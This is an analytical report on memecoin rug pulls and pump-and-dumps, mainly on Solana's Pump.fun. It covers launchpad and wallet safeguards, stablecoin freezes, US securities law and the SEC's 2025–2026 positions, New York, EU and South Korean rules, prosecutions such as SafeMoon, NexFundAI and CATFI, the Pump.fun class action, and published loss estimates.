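Exchange employees know about listings in advance, and a listing usually raises a token's price. Exchanges forbid staff to trade on this knowledge, but a former Coinbase manager went to prison for passing it on. *Insider Trading in Cryptocurrency Markets* (Félez-Viñas, Johnson and Putniņš, 2022) estimated that insiders had bought ahead of 10% to 25% of the listings it examined. Listing reviews can therefore give insiders a new way to profit while protecting buyers from cruder frauds.

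### Safeguards on launchpads, trackers and wallets

Some launchpads discourage snipers by charging a very high fee on the first trades and lowering it over the next few seconds or minutes. In the earlier Pump.fun example, an insider who spent the first 2 SOL made a profit of 3.1 SOL after other people spent 20 SOL. If the launchpad had taken half of that first purchase as a fee, the profit would have dropped to about 0.65 SOL. The fee does less to deter a creator who receives part of it.

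There is little public evidence of how well high launch fees work. The fees that HAWK's team described did not prevent that coin's collapse, and a fee on the first public trades could not affect investors who had bought before the launch.

Pump.fun shows a token's largest holders and labels the creator's wallet. Price-tracking sites also show security information, but Mongardini and Mei found that two of them, DexScreener and GeckoTerminal, put important warnings at the bottom of the page. Neither site gave alerts for wash trading. Mongardini and Mei add that people trust these sites for their listing requirements, so a manipulated token looks more credible once listed.

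The sites could detect some wash trading automatically. Luo and colleagues count how often a wallet makes a buy and a sell of the same number of tokens in consecutive trades, then compare that count with the change in the wallet's holdings. A wallet that trades constantly but ends with the same holdings is probably simulating demand. An alert based on this would be easier to understand than the percentage of tokens held by the top ten holders.

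Wallets such as Phantom can warn people just before they buy, and many wallets simulate a transaction and show its expected result. Good evidence that such warnings stop people from buying is hard to find. If wallets relied on scanners that flag half of all legitimate tokens, users would soon learn to click past the warnings.

### Freezing stablecoins

If the operators of a rug pull hold the proceeds in stablecoins, which are dollar-backed tokens, the issuer may still be able to freeze them. Circle, which issues USDC, and Tether, which issues USDT, can block an address from moving those coins. Circle generally waits for a legal order, while Tether also acts on police requests.

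Stablecoin issuers cannot initially freeze most of the money from rug pulls on Solana. Of the proceeds that Chen and colleagues traced, about 12% was in USDC or USDT and 88% was in SOL, which has no issuer that can freeze it. Some operators may later exchange their SOL for stablecoins or send it to a centralised exchange, which can block their account.

Freezes seem best suited to large cases. In that study, a single address received $10.6 million, about 59% of all the stablecoin proceeds, while the median address received $38, which is probably too little for anyone to get a court order.

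A freeze is also only temporary. The USDC linked to LIBRA could still be frozen three months after the collapse, but keeping it frozen depended on the buyers' legal case, and the judge later released it.

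## Whether a memecoin is a security, 2017–2026

A court can keep stolen money frozen only while someone has a legal claim to it. In the United States, the claims a memecoin's buyers can bring depend largely on whether the token is a security. Anyone who sells a security must register the sale with the SEC and publish detailed information, or qualify for an exemption. If the seller does neither, buyers can sue for their money back without proving that anyone deceived them.

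### The Howey test

US law lists many kinds of securities, including shares and bonds. A memecoin is not a share or a bond, because it gives its holder no right to income or assets. But the list also includes "investment contracts", a term Congress did not define. The Supreme Court did so in *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* (1946), a case about a company that sold plots in a citrus grove with contracts to manage them and share the profits. Under the Howey test, people buy an investment contract when they invest money in a common enterprise and reasonably expect profits from the efforts of others.

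Memecoin buyers clearly invest money, and the SEC staff did not dispute this part of the test. Free Writings' *SEC Staff Statement on Meme Coins and Commissioner Crenshaw's Response* (2025) nevertheless says that, in the staff's view, memecoins fail every part.

It is less clear whether memecoin buyers invest in a common enterprise. Some courts require investors' money to be pooled, while others accept a close link between the buyer's fortunes and the promoter's. Buyers on Pump.fun put their SOL into one bonding curve, and what they can all get back depends on the same price. But the SOL stays in the curve until a holder sells, and nobody spends it on a business.

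Most buyers also hope for a profit, so the hardest question is whether they expect it to come from other people's efforts. Courts look for managerial work that determines whether the enterprise succeeds. The maker of a joke coin promises no such work, and the coin's price depends on whether more people want it. But the price may depend almost entirely on what the promoter does next, as one TRUMP buyer assumed when he expected the president to post about the coin again. The main dispute is therefore whether promotion counts as managerial work.

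One token can be a security while another that works the same way is not. SQUID's makers told buyers they were building a game, which is much closer to a promise of managerial work than branding a token with a picture of a dog.

### From the DAO Report to the staff statement

The SEC first applied the test to tokens in July 2017, in a report on The DAO, an online organisation that sold tokens to raise money for projects. It concluded that the tokens were securities. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), the SEC under Jay Clayton, then its chair, and later under Gary Gensler held that securities law covered most or all interchangeable tokens. It mostly applied this view by suing issuers, which critics called regulation by enforcement. The SEC's disclosure case against Kim Kardashian depended on its view that EMAX was a security.

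On 27 February 2025, six weeks after Donald Trump launched his coin, the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance said that typical memecoins are not securities. Its *Staff Statement on Meme Coins* compared them to collectibles, reasoning that promoters do not pool buyers' money to develop anything and that any profit comes from speculation and market sentiment. Promoting a coin online and getting exchanges to list it would probably not change this. The staff concluded that sellers of typical memecoins do not have to register and that federal securities law does not protect the buyers.

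Hester Peirce, the commissioner who led the SEC's crypto task force, told Axios that the agency took the question off its agenda partly because it had a lot of other work (*Why the SEC staff ruled out actions on meme coins*, 2025).

The statement did not cover a product that someone merely labels a memecoin to avoid securities law. According to a footnote, the status of any particular coin depends on the facts about it and how it is sold. The commissioners had neither approved nor rejected the statement, and it had no legal force, so a court could ignore it.

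Commissioner Caroline Crenshaw published a rebuttal the same day, calling the staff's reading of the law incomplete and unsupported and objecting to treating a whole category of products as outside the SEC's reach (Cooley PubCo, 2025). Her objection is strongest for coins with an active team. The staff described a memecoin as a token inspired by a meme or trend whose promoter tries to attract an enthusiastic community of buyers, and this description also fits many tokens whose makers promise to build something. Her objection is weaker for a Pump.fun token with a name, a picture and no promises, because it involves hardly any managerial work.

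### The 2026 interpretation

The commissioners adopted much of the staff's view in March 2026. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, issued *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026), which replaces earlier staff statements on the subject. The release sorts tokens into five categories and puts memecoins under "digital collectibles", which are not themselves securities. It names WIF, a Solana memecoin, as an example. Dogecoin and Shiba Inu, which began as jokes, appear under "digital commodities" because the SEC links their value to working blockchain systems.

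A collectible can still be sold as part of an investment contract if the issuer attracts buyers by promising managerial work that should earn them a profit. The details of the promise matter:

- **Who made it.** Promises by the issuer or its agents count. A stranger's do not, unless the issuer authorised them or colluded with the stranger.
- **When.** Buyers must have received the promise before or during the sale. A later promise does not turn an earlier sale into a sale of securities.
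- **How specific it was.** A plan with milestones, staff and funding probably creates a reasonable expectation of profit, but a vague promise probably does not.

An investigator needs dated copies of a project's website and posts, because the ledger records the sales but not what buyers were told. The test can be hard to apply, as it is with LIBRA. Milei said the project would fund small businesses, which sounds like an enterprise, but he gave few details, and his promise would count only if he spoke with the issuer's authority or in collusion with it.

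Because the SEC's analysis emphasizes detail, a maker who publishes a careful roadmap is more likely to have sold a security than one who writes that something big is coming. The SEC stated that this part of its analysis does not limit its anti-fraud rules, but those rules apply only if there is a security.

A maker who sold an investment contract remains liable for earlier false statements and for failing to register, even after abandoning the project. Later resales of the token may stop being securities transactions once the maker publicly gives up. The SEC also wrote that royalties paid to a collectible's creator on each resale do not make the collectible a security, since holders get no share of them. The same reasoning probably applies to the trading fees that Pump.fun pays to creators.

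The release binds the agencies' staff more firmly than the 2025 statement did, but courts must still apply Howey. Venable's *New Paradigm for Crypto Assets* (2026) points out that the release creates no new legal obligations. The release also doesn't settle how state securities laws apply, so a state regulator could classify the same coin differently.

### What other laws still reach

When the staff statement came out, Cieplak, Fallon and colleagues (2025) wrote in *SEC Staff Clarifies That Meme Coins Are Not Securities* that who would oversee memecoins was an open question. No federal agency supervises them as the SEC supervises shares, but several agencies can act after a fraud.

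Federal prosecutors can charge wire fraud whether or not the thing sold is a security, because the offense covers any scheme to obtain money by deception using electronic communications. JD Supra's *SEC Staff Says Meme Coins Are Not Securities* adds that people who run pump-and-dumps may also face racketeering charges.

The CFTC can pursue fraud and manipulation in the sale of commodities, a term that covers much more than oil and wheat. According to a footnote in the SEC and CFTC release, any token that is neither a security nor a regulated payment stablecoin could be a commodity. But the CFTC does not supervise ordinary commodity trading, so it has no routine access to exchanges' customer records and usually learns of a fraud after the money is gone.

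Consumer protection law covers deceptive selling of almost anything, and the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general enforce it. New York's attorney general can also bring civil cases over fraud in securities or commodities without proving intent.

| Conduct | If the token is a security | If it is not | What is hard to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promising a product, then taking the money | securities fraud, and usually a failure to register | wire fraud, commodities fraud, consumer law | that the maker never meant to deliver |
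| Selling a honeypot token | securities fraud | wire fraud, commodities fraud, consumer law | who controlled the contract, and that they knew of the trap |
| Wash trading | a specific ban | general bans on deception and manipulation | that one person controlled both wallets and meant to mislead |
| Hiding payment for a promotion | the promoter must disclose the payment and its amount | the promoter must disclose a financial connection | that someone paid |
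| Insiders selling without comment | registration would reveal their holdings, and insider-trading law may apply | often nothing | a false statement, or a duty to speak |

The loss of securities law matters most in the last row. A seller in an ordinary transaction generally has no duty to volunteer information, so silence is not fraud unless it makes something else the seller said misleading. Similarly, the law behind the CFTC's anti-fraud rule does not let the agency require traders to reveal non-public information, except where a statement would otherwise mislead.

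Suppose a creator buys 20% of a new token in one visible wallet, says nothing about future plans and sells an hour later. Buyers lose money, but a prosecutor would struggle to identify a lie. If the creator had written "the team holds no tokens", the same sale would be strong evidence of fraud. Splitting the 20% among thirty wallets falls between these cases. A prosecutor could argue that the split itself was deceptive, but would have to prove that the creator controlled the wallets, meant them to look like separate buyers and misled people in a way that mattered to them.

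### The stalled federal bill

The CLARITY Act would have divided responsibility for crypto between the SEC and the CFTC by statute. The House of Representatives passed it by 294 votes to 134 in July 2025, but on 15 September 2026 it got 49 of the 60 votes it needed to advance in the Senate, according to MeriTalk's *Barr Looks to SEC, CFTC to Advance Crypto Regulation* (2026). CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026) reported that a few Republicans joined Democrats in opposing it. Finanzen.net's *Krypto-Gesetz CLARITY Act gescheitert* (2026) reported that Democratic negotiators said they had blocked it over unresolved ethics questions about Trump's crypto wealth.

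The agencies are trying to write rules without the bill. In August the SEC proposed "Regulation Crypto Assets", which would exempt some token sales from registration and give some tokens a conditional safe harbour. The proposal would mainly help issuers whose tokens might be securities, so it would add little protection for buyers of ordinary memecoins.

Agency rules are also easier to reverse than a statute. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, said in August that lasting rules require legislation. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take over in January 2027. *Krypto-Regulierung* (2026), an article on aktiencheck.de, reports that some Democrats are considering a bill that would give the SEC a larger role, and that seven of the ten seats at the SEC and CFTC were vacant. As of December 2026, the SEC does not consider a typical memecoin a security, but a court has the final say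 on any particular coin, and a future SEC could reverse that position.

### New York's attempt to define a rug pull

New York legislators have tried to make rug pulls a separate crime, and two versions of their bill show how hard the crime is to define. The first, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the penal law* (2025), would have made it a rug pull for a developer who owned more than 10% of a token's supply to sell more than 10% within five years, whether or not anyone was deceived. It would also have required developers to publish their holdings on their website's landing page.

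An investigator could have applied much of that test using only the ledger. But it would have criminalized an honest founder who openly sold 11% over four years, and not the 13-year-old who sold about 5% of his Pump.fun token within minutes.

The New York State Assembly's amended bill drops the threshold and the duty to publish holdings. A prosecutor would have to prove that a developer intended to defraud and misrepresented or left out something important about the token's development, utility or purpose. The prosecutor would also have to prove that the developer then sold a significant share or abandoned the project, and that this was the main cause of a substantial fall in the token's value. Sales under a plan disclosed at launch would be exempt.

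This is fairer to honest founders, but it brings back the problem of proving intent. It also fits memecoins poorly, because a maker who claims no utility has little to misrepresent, and a lie about how many tokens the team holds may not count. A separate offence of "virtual token fraud" would cover that lie, since it applies to any deliberate deception in a token sale. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, a $5 million fine, or both. BillTrack50's *NY A06515* (2025) still listed the bill as in committee in mid-2026, and the bill will lapse unless it passes before the legislative session ends.

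### The EU and South Korea

The EU largely avoids the Howey question because its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) covers most tokens that are not already financial instruments. MiCA's rules for ordinary tokens have applied since 30 December 2024. Someone who offers a token to the public must normally be a legal entity and publish a white paper, a document that describes the project, the people behind it and the risks. Regulators do not approve the white paper in advance, but buyers can claim compensation if it misleads them.

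Most launchpad tokens raise too little to need a white paper under MiCA, which exempts offers that raise no more than €1 million in the EU over 12 months. The 85 SOL a Pump.fun token collects before it graduates is far below that limit. If an EU exchange later lists the token on its own initiative and no white paper exists, the exchange must produce one, though it may know very little about an anonymous creator.

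MiCA's rules on market abuse are stricter than any that apply to a non-security in the United States. They ban insider dealing as well as wash trading and other manipulation, so a team member who sells because they know the project is about to close can break the law without making a false statement. But like the EU rule on undisclosed promotion, these rules may not cover a token that trades only on a DEX, as a typical memecoin does in its first hours, when insiders usually sell.

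South Korea's Virtual Asset User Protection Act, in force since 19 July 2024, mainly regulates exchanges and traders. It requires exchanges to keep customers' money safe, watch for unusual trading and report it. It bans insider trading, manipulation and fraud in virtual assets, punishable by at least one year in prison or a fine of three to five times the profit. Profits of 5 billion won or more can bring a life sentence.

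The act does not require a token's maker to publish a white paper, so Korean buyers may know less about a new token than MiCA would entitle them to know. The act's bans on manipulation apply whether or not a token is listed, so as written they are broader than MiCA's. But enforcement relies heavily on exchanges, and no company has to monitor a token that trades only on a DEX.

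## Prosecutions and lawsuits, 2018–2026

Early criminal cases over tokens mostly involved companies that had sold them to raise money. In April 2018, for example, US authorities arrested founders of Centra Tech, which had raised about $25 million for a crypto debit card by lying about its business partners. Those founders ran the company under their own names, but memecoin makers are often anonymous, so investigators first have to identify them.

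### Frosties, 2022

Frosties was a collection of 8,888 NFTs of cartoon characters. Its makers promised buyers giveaways and early access to an online game. The collection sold out soon after its launch in January 2022, and within a day or so the makers shut down the project and moved about $1.1 million to other wallets. The criminal complaint cites unusually direct evidence of intent, a message in the project's chat in which one of the makers said he had never intended to keep it going.

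On 24 March 2022, about two and a half months after the rug pull, federal agents arrested Ethan Nguyen and Andre Llacuna, both 20, in Los Angeles. Prosecutors in New York charged them with conspiracy to commit wire fraud and conspiracy to commit money laundering. The pair had been about to sell a second collection, Embers, and expected it to raise about $1.5 million. The case shows how quickly investigators can identify the people behind a rug pull. The press covered the arrests far more than anything that followed, and no verdict or sentence was widely reported.

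### SafeMoon, 2021–2026

SafeMoon launched on BNB Smart Chain in March 2021 with a 10% tax on trades. Half of the tax went to existing holders, and SafeMoon's creators said the other half would support the liquidity pool, which they claimed to have locked. But SafeMoon's contract sent the pool's LP tokens to an address the owner controlled. The security firm CertiK reported this in an audit that May.

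SafeMoon was a crypto token whose market capitalisation once exceeded $8 billion. In April 2022 the YouTube investigator Stephen Findeisen published evidence that money from its liquidity had gone through another wallet to a company run by SafeMoon's chief executive, Braden John Karony. In November 2023 US prosecutors charged Karony, SafeMoon's creator Kyle Nagy and its former technology chief Thomas Smith with conspiring to commit securities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. They alleged that the three had taken millions of dollars from the supposedly locked liquidity.

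Smith pleaded guilty and cooperated. In May 2025 a Brooklyn jury convicted Karony on all counts after hearing that he had spent investors' money on houses and sports cars. A judge sentenced him to 100 months in prison in February 2026 and ordered him to forfeit $7.5 million and two homes. Nagy is believed to be in Russia, where he reportedly complained to police that two security officers had extorted $4.5 million from him.

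### NexFundAI, 2024

In 2024 the FBI created a token, NexFundAI, and a fake company to go with it. People working undercover as the token's promoters then approached market makers. Three market makers, ZM Quant, CLS Global and MyTrade, allegedly agreed to wash trade NexFundAI to attract buyers. One of the accused told the supposed clients that they could profit only if other buyers lost money.

On 9 October 2024, within months of the token's creation, prosecutors in Boston announced charges against 18 people and companies. They had also investigated real tokens, including Saitama, which was once worth billions of dollars on paper. They seized more than $25 million in crypto and shut down bots that had been wash trading about 60 tokens.

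CLS Global pleaded guilty and agreed to pay about $428,000. The founder of another market maker, Gotbit, got eight months in prison, and the firm forfeited about $23 million. Gotbit's case concerned work for real clients rather than the FBI's token.

Matching purchases and sales on a blockchain may suggest wash trading without showing why the trades were made, a common difficulty in these investigations. The sting let the FBI record firms explaining their reasons. However, the method only catches people who sell a service to strangers, because a creator who wash trades with their own wallets has no reason to talk to an undercover client.

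### CATFI, 2025–2026

South Korean prosecutors announced their first case over a rug pull on a decentralised exchange on 27 May 2026. It concerned CATFI, a token that a small group had launched on Pump.fun in early 2025. According to Bitcoinist, the alleged ringleader, identified only as Park, posed as an influencer with no stake in CATFI and recommended it to his followers under the name "EtherFather". Others ran the project's official accounts, bought or faked followers and published false announcements. CryptoPotato's *South Korea Cracks Down on CatFi Rugpull* adds that the group spread its holdings across several wallets, traded between them and falsely claimed to have locked up tokens.

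CATFI rose about 1,001-fold in price in 26 hours, and about 6,000 people bought it. Prosecutors say the group spent about 10 million won (roughly $7,000) and took out about 400 million won ($270,000).

Under Pump.fun's pricing formula, a small early purchase could secure control of a token. If SOL was worth about $200 at the time, $7,000 was 35 SOL. Spending that much before anyone else bought would have secured about 58% of the supply, ignoring fees. The group also had to pay for promotion, so it probably spent less than that on the token.

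If CATFI's 1,001-fold rise began at the curve's opening price, its market capitalisation peaked at about $5.6 million, but its main pool would have held only about 700 SOL, or $140,000. The group therefore could not have taken $270,000 from that pool in a single sale at the peak, and probably sold in stages while new buyers kept arriving.

Only 256 buyers, about 4% of the total, reported losses. Together they lost about 900 million won, an average of 3.5 million (about $2,300) each. Even without unreported losses, the combined loss is more than twice what prosecutors say the group took. The rest must have gone to other traders and fees, stayed in the pool, or reached wallets that prosecutors did not connect to the group.

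CryptoPotato reports that blockchain analysts had traced the wallets and publicly named suspects, but police closed the case after the suspects blamed hackers. The Financial Services Commission, Korea's financial regulator, later referred it to prosecutors, who investigated with financial and tax authorities. One suspect hid for three months and used disguises. Prosecutors charged three people over the scheme and two others with helping the ringleader escape, according to Bitcoinist.

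| Case | What the accused allegedly took | From scheme to charges | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frosties | about $1.1 million | 2.5 months | two arrests, no widely reported sentence |
| SafeMoon | millions of dollars | 32 months from launch | 100 months in prison for Karony |
| NexFundAI | fees for wash trading | months for the decoy, years for some other tokens | guilty pleas, prison and forfeitures |
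| CATFI | about 400 million won | about 15 months | five people indicted |

### From addresses to people

An investigator can often link an address to a name by finding a transfer between it and a centralised exchange, because the exchange has usually checked its customer's identity. The transfer may be a deposit to cash out proceeds or a withdrawal to give a new wallet the small amount of SOL or ETH it needs for fees. With a court order or similar legal power, the investigator can then get the customer's name, bank details and login records from the exchange.

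Promoting a scheme creates a second set of records. A messaging service may have records of the e-mail address, phone number and internet connection used for an account, even if the account uses a false name. Promoters may also carelessly include their real first names in their aliases. In the Frosties case, prosecutors listed "Joboethan" among Ethan Nguyen's aliases and "heyandre" as Andre Llacuna's.

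The blockchain shows only that someone used a wallet's key, so a claim that a hacker stole the key can be hard to disprove from transactions alone. Investigators can check whether the supposed victim reported the theft at the time, kept using the wallet or later received the money. In SafeMoon, prosecutors could also trace the money to Karony's purchases and get an account from Smith, who had worked inside the company. Amateur analysts can do much of the tracing, but they usually cannot demand bank records or offer an insider a plea deal.

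### The Justice Department's April 2025 memo

On 7 April 2025 Todd Blanche, then the US deputy attorney general, disbanded the Justice Department's National Cryptocurrency Enforcement Team in a memo titled *Ending Regulation by Prosecution*. He told prosecutors not to pursue exchanges, mixers and wallet providers for what their users did, or for breaking regulations unknowingly. He also discouraged them from bringing charges that would require a court to decide whether a token is a security, if they could charge wire fraud instead.

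Blanche kept investor fraud as a priority and specifically mentioned rug pulls. SafeMoon's trial went ahead the following month with the securities charge included. Law360's *Crypto Founder Stole Millions From NFT Investors, Feds Say* describes another federal case, in which a Miami founder faces securities and wire fraud charges. He raised more than $10 million for an NFT marketplace, and prosecutors say he spent investors' money on gambling and crypto trades.

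The memo therefore gives little legal protection to people who carry out rug pulls, though prosecutors may be less able to find them after losing a specialist team. The memo matters more to companies whose services these people use. Buyers who blame a launchpad for their losses may have to sue it themselves.

### The class action against Pump.fun

Memecoin buyers filed two class actions in New York in January 2025 against Baton Corporation, the company behind Pump.fun, and its founders, Alon Cohen, Dylan Kerler and Noah Tweedale. According to DLA Piper's *Meme coins alleged to be securities in two new class actions* (2025), the original complaints accused them of promoting and selling unregistered securities.

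The court combined the suits, and the buyers added claims under RICO, a US racketeering law that lets people harmed by a pattern of certain crimes sue for three times their losses. The buyers also sued Solana Labs, the Solana Foundation and Jito Labs, whose software lets Solana traders pay for priority, but dropped Jito in September 2025. Wolf Popper, one of their law firms, said the buyers also wanted the court to cancel all Pump.fun token transactions and appoint a receiver.

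The buyers called Pump.fun an "insider-rigged casino", DL News reported. They said they had obtained more than 5,000 private messages showing discussions between engineers at Solana Labs and Pump.fun. Crypto Valley Journal reported that the topics included "validator and priority inclusion paths", which concern whose transactions go through first. The engineers might have had good technical reasons to discuss this, so the topic alone does not show that they helped insiders.

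Unnamed influencers also told the buyers' lawyers that they or their peers had secretly promoted tokens in return for being told in advance which ones to buy, and had then sold on a schedule to avoid crashing the price. If true, this would be stronger evidence of deception than the engineers' messages. But The Decentralised cautioned that the lawyers could have picked the most damaging messages and presented them in the worst light.

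Judge Colleen McMahon let the buyers revise their complaint in December 2025. In March 2026 the defendants asked her to dismiss it, arguing that the buyers had not established jurisdiction or shown that the tokens were securities (Perera, 2026, *Pump.Fun Seeks Dismissal Of Meme Coin Buyers' Suit*).

On 31 August 2026, McMahon dismissed the securities claims, which concerned two tokens, FRED and GRIFFAIN, because the tokens' buyers had not invested in a common enterprise. Solana Compass' *Federal Judge Clears Solana Labs and Foundation from Burwick Law's Class-Action Lawsuit* gives her reasons. Putting buyers' SOL into one bonding curve was not enough, and insiders buying early and selling before a collapse was "the opposite of the shared fortunes a common venture requires". Baton's fortunes did not depend on the buyers' either, since it collected a fee whether they made or lost money.

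Under this reasoning, the better buyers prove that insiders profited at their expense, the less the token looks like a shared investment and the harder it becomes to use securities law. The ruling does not cover every memecoin, however. The lawyer Ariel Givner noted that it applies where a token offers its holders no shared goal of profit, according to Protos' *Solana Labs dropped from Burwick Law's Pump Fun lawsuit*.

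McMahon dismissed all claims against Solana Labs, the Solana Foundation and their executives, but let two buyers' racketeering claims against Baton and its founders continue. Protos lists the alleged crimes as wire fraud, illegal gambling and unlicensed money transmission. The wire fraud allegation rests on Cohen's public statements. At this stage a judge asks whether the allegations would support a claim if true, so the ruling does not establish that anyone committed these crimes.

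The two buyers can no longer recover their trading losses, because they had not shown that the alleged crimes directly caused those losses. They can still pursue the fees they paid and losses from getting worse prices on their trades. Solana Compass repeats an estimate that Pump.fun's users lost $4–5.5 billion, but that figure is now a poor guide to the case's potential value. The fees are a better starting point, though the court would first have to let the two buyers represent the others.

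The racketeering claims could still fail. The same law firm, Burwick Law, also brought a lawsuit over LIBRA, in which another New York judge found that six months of token launches did not establish a pattern of racketeering, according to Protos' *Burwick Law loses LIBRA lawsuit against Hayden Davis*. Pump.fun has operated since January 2024, so its founders may find it harder to argue that the alleged conduct was too brief.

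The suit also shows how hard it is to sue promoters. It accused 25 influencers of promoting Pump.fun tokens, in some cases while hiding their pay and holdings. More than a year and a half after the first filing, the plaintiffs' lawyers had not served any of the 25. McMahon gave the lawyers until 10 September to explain why she should not dismiss those claims too.

### How rare prosecutions are

Cernera and colleagues counted 294,091 one-day rug pulls on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain up to March 2022, and Chen and colleagues labelled 76,469 rug pulls on Solana in the first half of 2025. Together, that is about 74,000 suspect tokens for each of five prosecutions: Frosties, SafeMoon, NexFundAI, CATFI and the McAfee case. There have been other prosecutions, including several of NFT sellers, but even 100 cases would leave about 3,700 suspect tokens for each.

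Enforcement would look even rarer if measured against all tokens. Digital AI Finance (2026), a set of course slides, reports that over 6 million were created on Pump.fun by early 2025, but many of those were jokes or experiments that hardly anyone bought.

These ratios don't measure a rug puller's chance of facing charges, because one person can create thousands of tokens and a single prosecution can cover many of them. The researchers' labels do not establish fraud, and some of the labelled tokens had no buyers. The token counts also leave out many blockchains and years. Some cases may be sealed, or may appear in court records as ordinary fraud with no mention of a rug pull. Prosecutors may still bring others, since they took 32 months to charge SafeMoon's makers.

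The risk also depends heavily on the amount taken. The average one-day rug pull on BNB Smart Chain gained about $340, while the CATFI group allegedly took about 800 times as much. Few police forces would investigate a single $340 theft by an anonymous thief. But if investigators can link hundreds of such tokens to one person, prosecutors may be able to charge that person with one large fraud.

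## How much the schemes take and who repeats them, 2021–2026

Published estimates of how much rug pulls and token pump-and-dumps take range from about $30 million to several billion dollars a year. The estimates differ mostly because they measure different things, such as operators' profits, buyers' spending or the fall in a token's market value. A single case can also account for most of a year's total.

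### Totals dominated by one case

Chainalysis estimated that rug pulls took $2.8 billion in 2021, more than a third of the money it attributed to crypto scams that year. About 90% of the $2.8 billion came from Thodex, a centralised exchange in Turkey that suddenly stopped withdrawals, according to The Defiant's *Rug-Pullers and Black-Hats Ran Wild in 2021 With $2.2B Lost to Theft*. Thodex was not a rug pull in the sense used here, because its customers lost assets they had left with a company, and the case did not depend on a new token or a liquidity pool.

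ExecutiveBiz puts Thodex's take at over $2.6 billion, which leaves roughly $200 million for all the other cases. Fortune (2022) reported that those were all sham projects in decentralised finance (DeFi), meaning financial services run by smart contracts. The largest was AnubisDAO, which took about $58 million. It had no website or white paper, and its developers used pseudonyms, according to PYMNTS's *2021 Crypto Scams Top $7.7B, Fueled by DeFi-Friendly ‘Rug Pulls’*. Buyers put crypto into its liquidity pool, and the money disappeared in less than a day.

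DappRadar, a firm that tracks blockchain applications, reported far larger rug-pull losses in early 2025 than the $90 million it had counted in the same months of 2024. But 92% of the 2025 total came from the collapse of one token, Mantra's OM, according to *Crypto rug pulls have slowed, but are now more devastating*. Mantra's founders strongly deny that the collapse was a rug pull, and if they are right, only 8% of the total remains.

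### Chainalysis's counts of suspect tokens

For 2022, Chainalysis looked for suspicious price falls instead of adding up known cases. People launched 1.1 million tokens on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain that year, but only 40,521 attracted much trading. Of those, 9,902 fell in price by 90% within a week, and Chainalysis labelled them suspected pump-and-dumps. Outside buyers spent $4.6 billion on them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Quarter of Crypto Tokens Linked to Pump-and-Dump*. Their creators made only an estimated $30 million, or about $3,000 per token, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Nearly 25% of New Crypto Tokens Launched in 2022 Bear On-Chain Characteristics*.

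The first figure is about 150 times the second because it measures spending rather than losses. Someone who buys $100 of a token, sells for $90 and spends the $90 on it again adds $190 to the spending total but can lose at most $100. The $30 million may be too low, since it leaves out sales by any of the creators' wallets that Chainalysis did not connect to them.

Chainalysis's percentages also do not form a trend. For 2023, Chainalysis flagged 54% of the tokens listed on Ethereum. Their creators made an average of $2,672 per token, and the tokens accounted for only 1.3% of trading on Ethereum's DEXs, according to Economy Middle East. For 2024, Chainalysis's *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) linked over 74,000 tokens to suspected pump-and-dumps, less than 4% of the more than 2 million launched. IT-Online reports that the number was up 75% from 2023. The percentage fell while the number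 rose because the 2024 figure is a share of all launches, most of which never reached a DEX.

HODL FM gives a count for 2024 that is almost twice as high, at 137,158 suspect tokens, and also attributes it to Chainalysis. It puts these tokens at 4.52% of launches, which implies about 3 million launches instead of 2 million. The two counts probably come from different versions of the analysis.

Chainalysis's most recent total for all crypto scams is an estimated $17 billion for 2025, which Burns Koven (2026) cited in testimony prepared for the US Senate's committee on aging. The total includes many scams that involve no new token, so it cannot be used as an estimate for rug pulls.

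### What "98.6% of Pump.fun tokens" means

The often-quoted claim that 98.6% of Pump.fun tokens are pump-and-dumps comes from Solidus Labs' *The 2025 Rug Pull Report* (2025). Solidus, which sells market surveillance software, examined over 7 million tokens that were created between January 2024 and March 2025 and had at least five trades. Only 97,000 still had more than $1,000 of liquidity, and Solidus classed the rest as pump-and-dumps.

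Solidus's test doesn't consider who sold or what they had promised. At $150 per SOL, $1,000 is less than 7 SOL, and over half of the tokens with complete records in Gafarov's September 2026 data never passed 1 SOL. A token like that fails the test even though nobody pumped it. Solidus also left out tokens that had graduated, which were the most likely to have kept some liquidity. The 98.6% is therefore a fair estimate of the share of ungraduated tokens that end up nearly worthless, but a poor estimate of the share that were frauds. Pump.fun disputes the figure.

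Solidus also studied 388,000 pools on Raydium and found withdrawals of at least 90% of the liquidity in about 361,000 of them, or 93%. It calls these "soft" rug pulls, though this report's definition counts taking the liquidity as "hard". Lowering the threshold to 50% did not change the count, so people who withdrew at least half of a pool's liquidity nearly always took at least 90%.

The median withdrawal was about $2,832, a quarter were below $732, and the largest was $1.9 million. These amounts include the deployer's own deposit, so the typical profit was smaller than the typical withdrawal, possibly by a lot. For example, a deployer who deposits $2,500 worth of SOL, attracts $332 from buyers and withdraws $2,832 has made $332 before fees.

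### The Solana labels

Chen and colleagues' study of Solana, which labelled 76,469 of 100,063 new tokens as rug pulls, used more specific rules. The researchers avoided price data because tracking sites often gave different prices for the same token at the same moment. They first set aside every token that still had at least five transactions an hour over the latest 24 hours. They then labelled a quiet token a rug pull if it met any one of three conditions:

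- Its creator had kept the freeze authority, and someone had used it on at least one account.
- An address tied to the creator had profited from withdrawing liquidity, and trading then fell below five transactions an hour.
- The number of holders had fallen by at least 73% and stayed below its starting level, while the pool's balance of the token also fell.

The last condition is puzzling as written, because insiders add tokens to a pool and take out SOL when they sell. The researchers may have meant the SOL in the pool. The wording matters because this rule produced 79% of the labels.

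The audit found one mistake in 382 labels, which puts the rate of wrong labels below about 1.5% with 95% confidence. The researchers also checked 100 tokens that the rules had cleared and found that nine were rug pulls. If that sample was representative, the rules missed about 2,100 rug pulls, and the true share of rug pulls was 78.5% instead of 76.4%. Only about 15% of the correctly cleared tokens were still trading normally.

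The study measures a token's life from its creation to the first profit-taking by the people behind it.

| How insiders took the money | Tokens | Median life | Three-quarters were over within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling | 60,402 | 32 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Withdrawing liquidity | 15,606 | 55 minutes | 23 hours |
| Freezing buyers' accounts | 461 | 11.6 hours | 4.7 days |
| All | 76,469 | 35 minutes | 93 minutes |

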